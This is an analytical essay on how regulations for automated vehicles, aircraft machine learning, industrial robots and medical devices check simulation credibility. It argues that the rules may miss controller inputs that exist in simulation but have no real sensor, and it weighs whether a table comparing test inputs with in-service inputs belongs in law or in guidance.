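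The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, gives more detailed guidance in an appendix on credibility assessment, part of its interpretation of the regulation. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) sets out what a handbook for a single perception sensor should contain so that the model is credible within its simulator. This would help with the shuttle's camera. Friction has no sensor, so it has no sensor model or handbook, and an assessor checking the handbooks one by one wouldn't find a gap.

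### Physical tests as a backstop

Under the EU regulation, an approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness physical tests that fit the vehicle's operating conditions, including tests with a stationary pedestrian dummy and with one that crosses at 5 km/h. The dummies have to resemble real road users in the ways that matter to the sensors. A shuttle with no means of detecting pedestrians would fail these tests.

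Friction is harder to catch, but the regulation requires the test site's characteristics ("example: friction value") to correspond to the conditions for which the manufacturer wants approval. It also requires tests in different environmental conditions. If the authority tests on wet asphalt, the shuttle will hit the dummy at 9 km/h. For conditions that nobody tests, the manufacturer has to show by other means that the vehicle is safe, and for packed snow it would probably use the simulation.

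Under another clause, engineers who have to modify the driving system to make a test possible must document the change and ensure that it doesn't affect the result. The text gives map data as an example, so someone who entered the wet track's friction into the shuttle's map before the test would have to disclose it.

The UN texts may give assessors more discretion over physical testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed an explanation in April 2026 that would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, within the toolchain's scope and capability. A virtual test of the shuttle would again supply the exact friction value, so it wouldn't reveal that the real vehicle lacks this input. Some physical evidence would remain, because the manufacturer's own validation must still include track and road tests.

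### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. In the 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model operates and to set quality requirements for its data, including accuracy, timeliness and the ability to trace data to their origin. For a network that learns to recognise runways from recorded images, meeting these requirements would produce something close to a provenance record.

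The guidance covers models that learn from a fixed data set and don't change once in service. It leaves reinforcement learning to later work, so it doesn't cover policies trained that way in a simulator, which have no fixed data set to trace.

ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, is meant to set out a development process for machine learning in aircraft. In 2025 it was still a draft, and it concentrated on models trained on fixed data before delivery. Someone developing a learned flight controller would therefore have to argue from aviation's general rules, under which engineers specify what passes across each interface between systems. Those rules would quickly expose a missing airspeed sensor, but they might not expose an exact wind speed passed between two programs on the same computer.

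### Machinery and robots

Machine safety has the strictest rule about real sources, although it applies to only part of the machine. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. It relies on the established practice of treating each safety function as a chain, from an input device through logic to an output such as a brake. Engineers have to show that the whole chain is reliable enough. A common requirement for robots, performance level d, allows a dangerous failure rate of less than one in a million per hour:

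$$\lambda_{\text{sensor}} + \lambda_{\text{logic}} + \lambda_{\text{brake}} < 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

(Real calculations also account for duplicated parts and self-tests.) Nobody can fill in the first term for a sensor that doesn't exist, so anyone doing this calculation for a safety function has to check the inputs.

The policy that moves the arm is usually not a safety function. A separate controller, with its own sensors, stops the arm if somebody comes too close. The calculation would therefore leave out the 19 inputs of the gear-insertion policy, and if one of them had no source, the arm would probably just insert the gear badly. This separation is less reassuring for a walking robot, because the robot needs the policy's ordinary inputs to stay upright.

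The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. If a machine's safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the new regulation requires its technical file to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. An honest description would show that an input has no sensor, but the regulation doesn't require a list of inputs or a validated sensor model. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that covers a policy that stops learning before delivery.

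### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final, nonbinding guidance on the credibility of computational models in November 2023. Under it, a manufacturer first states the question the simulation should answer and how the model will help answer it. The manufacturer then rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Greater risk requires stronger evidence. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology, not stand-alone machine learning, and addresses whether the model is good enough for the question.

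Such an assessment might miss a problem with an insulin pump. A simulated patient has an exact blood glucose level at every moment, but a real pump relies on a sensor under the skin, whose readings lag behind the blood by several minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre each minute and the reading is ten minutes late, the reading will be 20 milligrams per decilitre too high. The pump may keep delivering insulin at a reading of 90 when the true level is 70, which is close to dangerously low. Even a physiologically perfect simulation wouldn't reveal this problem if the simulated controller read the exact blood level.

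Developers of these controllers have long known about the lag. In 2008 the FDA accepted a diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers, and the simulator included a model of the glucose sensor. In September 2023 the FDA issued separate guidance for devices that automatically adjust treatment based on a physiological measurement. The guidance covers the sensor as part of the control loop, including what happens when its signal is wrong or missing. An input with no sensor would be hard to hide in a submission that follows this guidance.

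### Where the input check is explicit

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Closest thing to an input check | Demand on simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | A list of all inputs, without their sources | Credible toolchain; sensor models are one validation option |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | In force from the end of January 2027 at the earliest | System description and safety case | Credible toolchain with documented limits |
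| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Agreed; each country decides what to incorporate | System description and safety case | Credible toolchain with documented limits |
| ISO 21448, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 | Published; binding only where a law or contract says so | Analysis of sensor limits and input ranges | Evidence that tests represent real use |
| EASA guidance | 2024 guidance, with formal specifications proposed in 2025 | Traceable origin of training data | Data that represent real operation |
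| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | A complete chain of devices, for safety functions only | No general credibility procedure |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Description of systems that depend on sensor data | Description of testing and validation |
| FDA simulation guidance | Final since 2023, not binding | None; separate guidance covers control loops | Evidence in proportion to risk |

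The texts about simulation, including the EU's credibility assessment, its UN counterpart and the FDA's 2023 guidance, are mainly about how well a model matches the world. A simulator could pass with an excellent model of friction or blood glucose while giving the controller a value that no real device will supply.

But the EU's list of input variables, the chain of devices in robot safety and the FDA's guidance on control loops all contradict it. These concern the machine, and they are often more explicit about sensors than anything in the simulation texts. A step that compares the inputs a policy had in the simulated test with those it has on the machine seems to be missing. In the shuttle's case, one engineer might correctly approve the friction model and another the list of sensors, and the shuttle would still brake too late.

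### Should the comparison be a rule?

An explicit rule could require the manufacturer to state, for every input to the policy, what supplies it in each test and what supplies it in service. The shuttle's friction input would fail this check before any track testing, because no sensor supplies it in service. For a policy with 40 inputs, the manufacturer would fill in a table with 40 rows, and an assessor could spot an empty cell without special knowledge of simulation. Leaving the question to the manufacturer's safety argument is riskier, because someone who forgot that friction has no sensor will probably also forget to mention it there.

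Supporters of goal-based rules, which set an aim and let the manufacturer show how it meets it, also argue with good reason that a complete table doesn't make the shuttle safe. The manufacturer could write "friction estimator" in the empty cell and supply a one-line program that always returns 0.8. The row would be complete, but the shuttle would still hit the pedestrian on a wet road. A policy that reads only camera images would pass trivially because every pixel comes from a camera, even if the camera performs badly in the dark. A safety case can cover whether the information is good enough, which matters most.

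Explicit rules also need boundaries, which can be awkward to draw. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a proposal to include animals in the UN regulation's definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting. A rule about "every input" would raise similar questions, such as whether a stored map counts as one input or many, and whether a constant counts at all.

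GlobalAutoRegs reports that, according to the co-chair of the group that drafted the UN texts, the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This leaves much of the judgment to the people who read the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop on using the automated-driving text as the basis for virtual testing under other vehicle rules. Most participants supported the idea, but they still had to agree on safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. The UN regulation on driver assistance systems already has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, and any gap in this kind of text will affect more vehicles as more regulations adopt it.

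The two approaches are compatible, and the comparison probably belongs in guidance rather than law. A guidance document can require a table without implying that a complete table makes a vehicle safe, and the definition of an input is easier to revise there than in a treaty text. For the shuttle's friction input, the table would have "exact value from the simulator" in one column and "0.8" in the other. The table would only ensure that someone asks whether each source is accurate enough, and the safety case would still have to show that it is. The timing is convenient, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts reviewed a draft guidance document for the new regulations in September 2026 and that the working group foresees at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations themselves.
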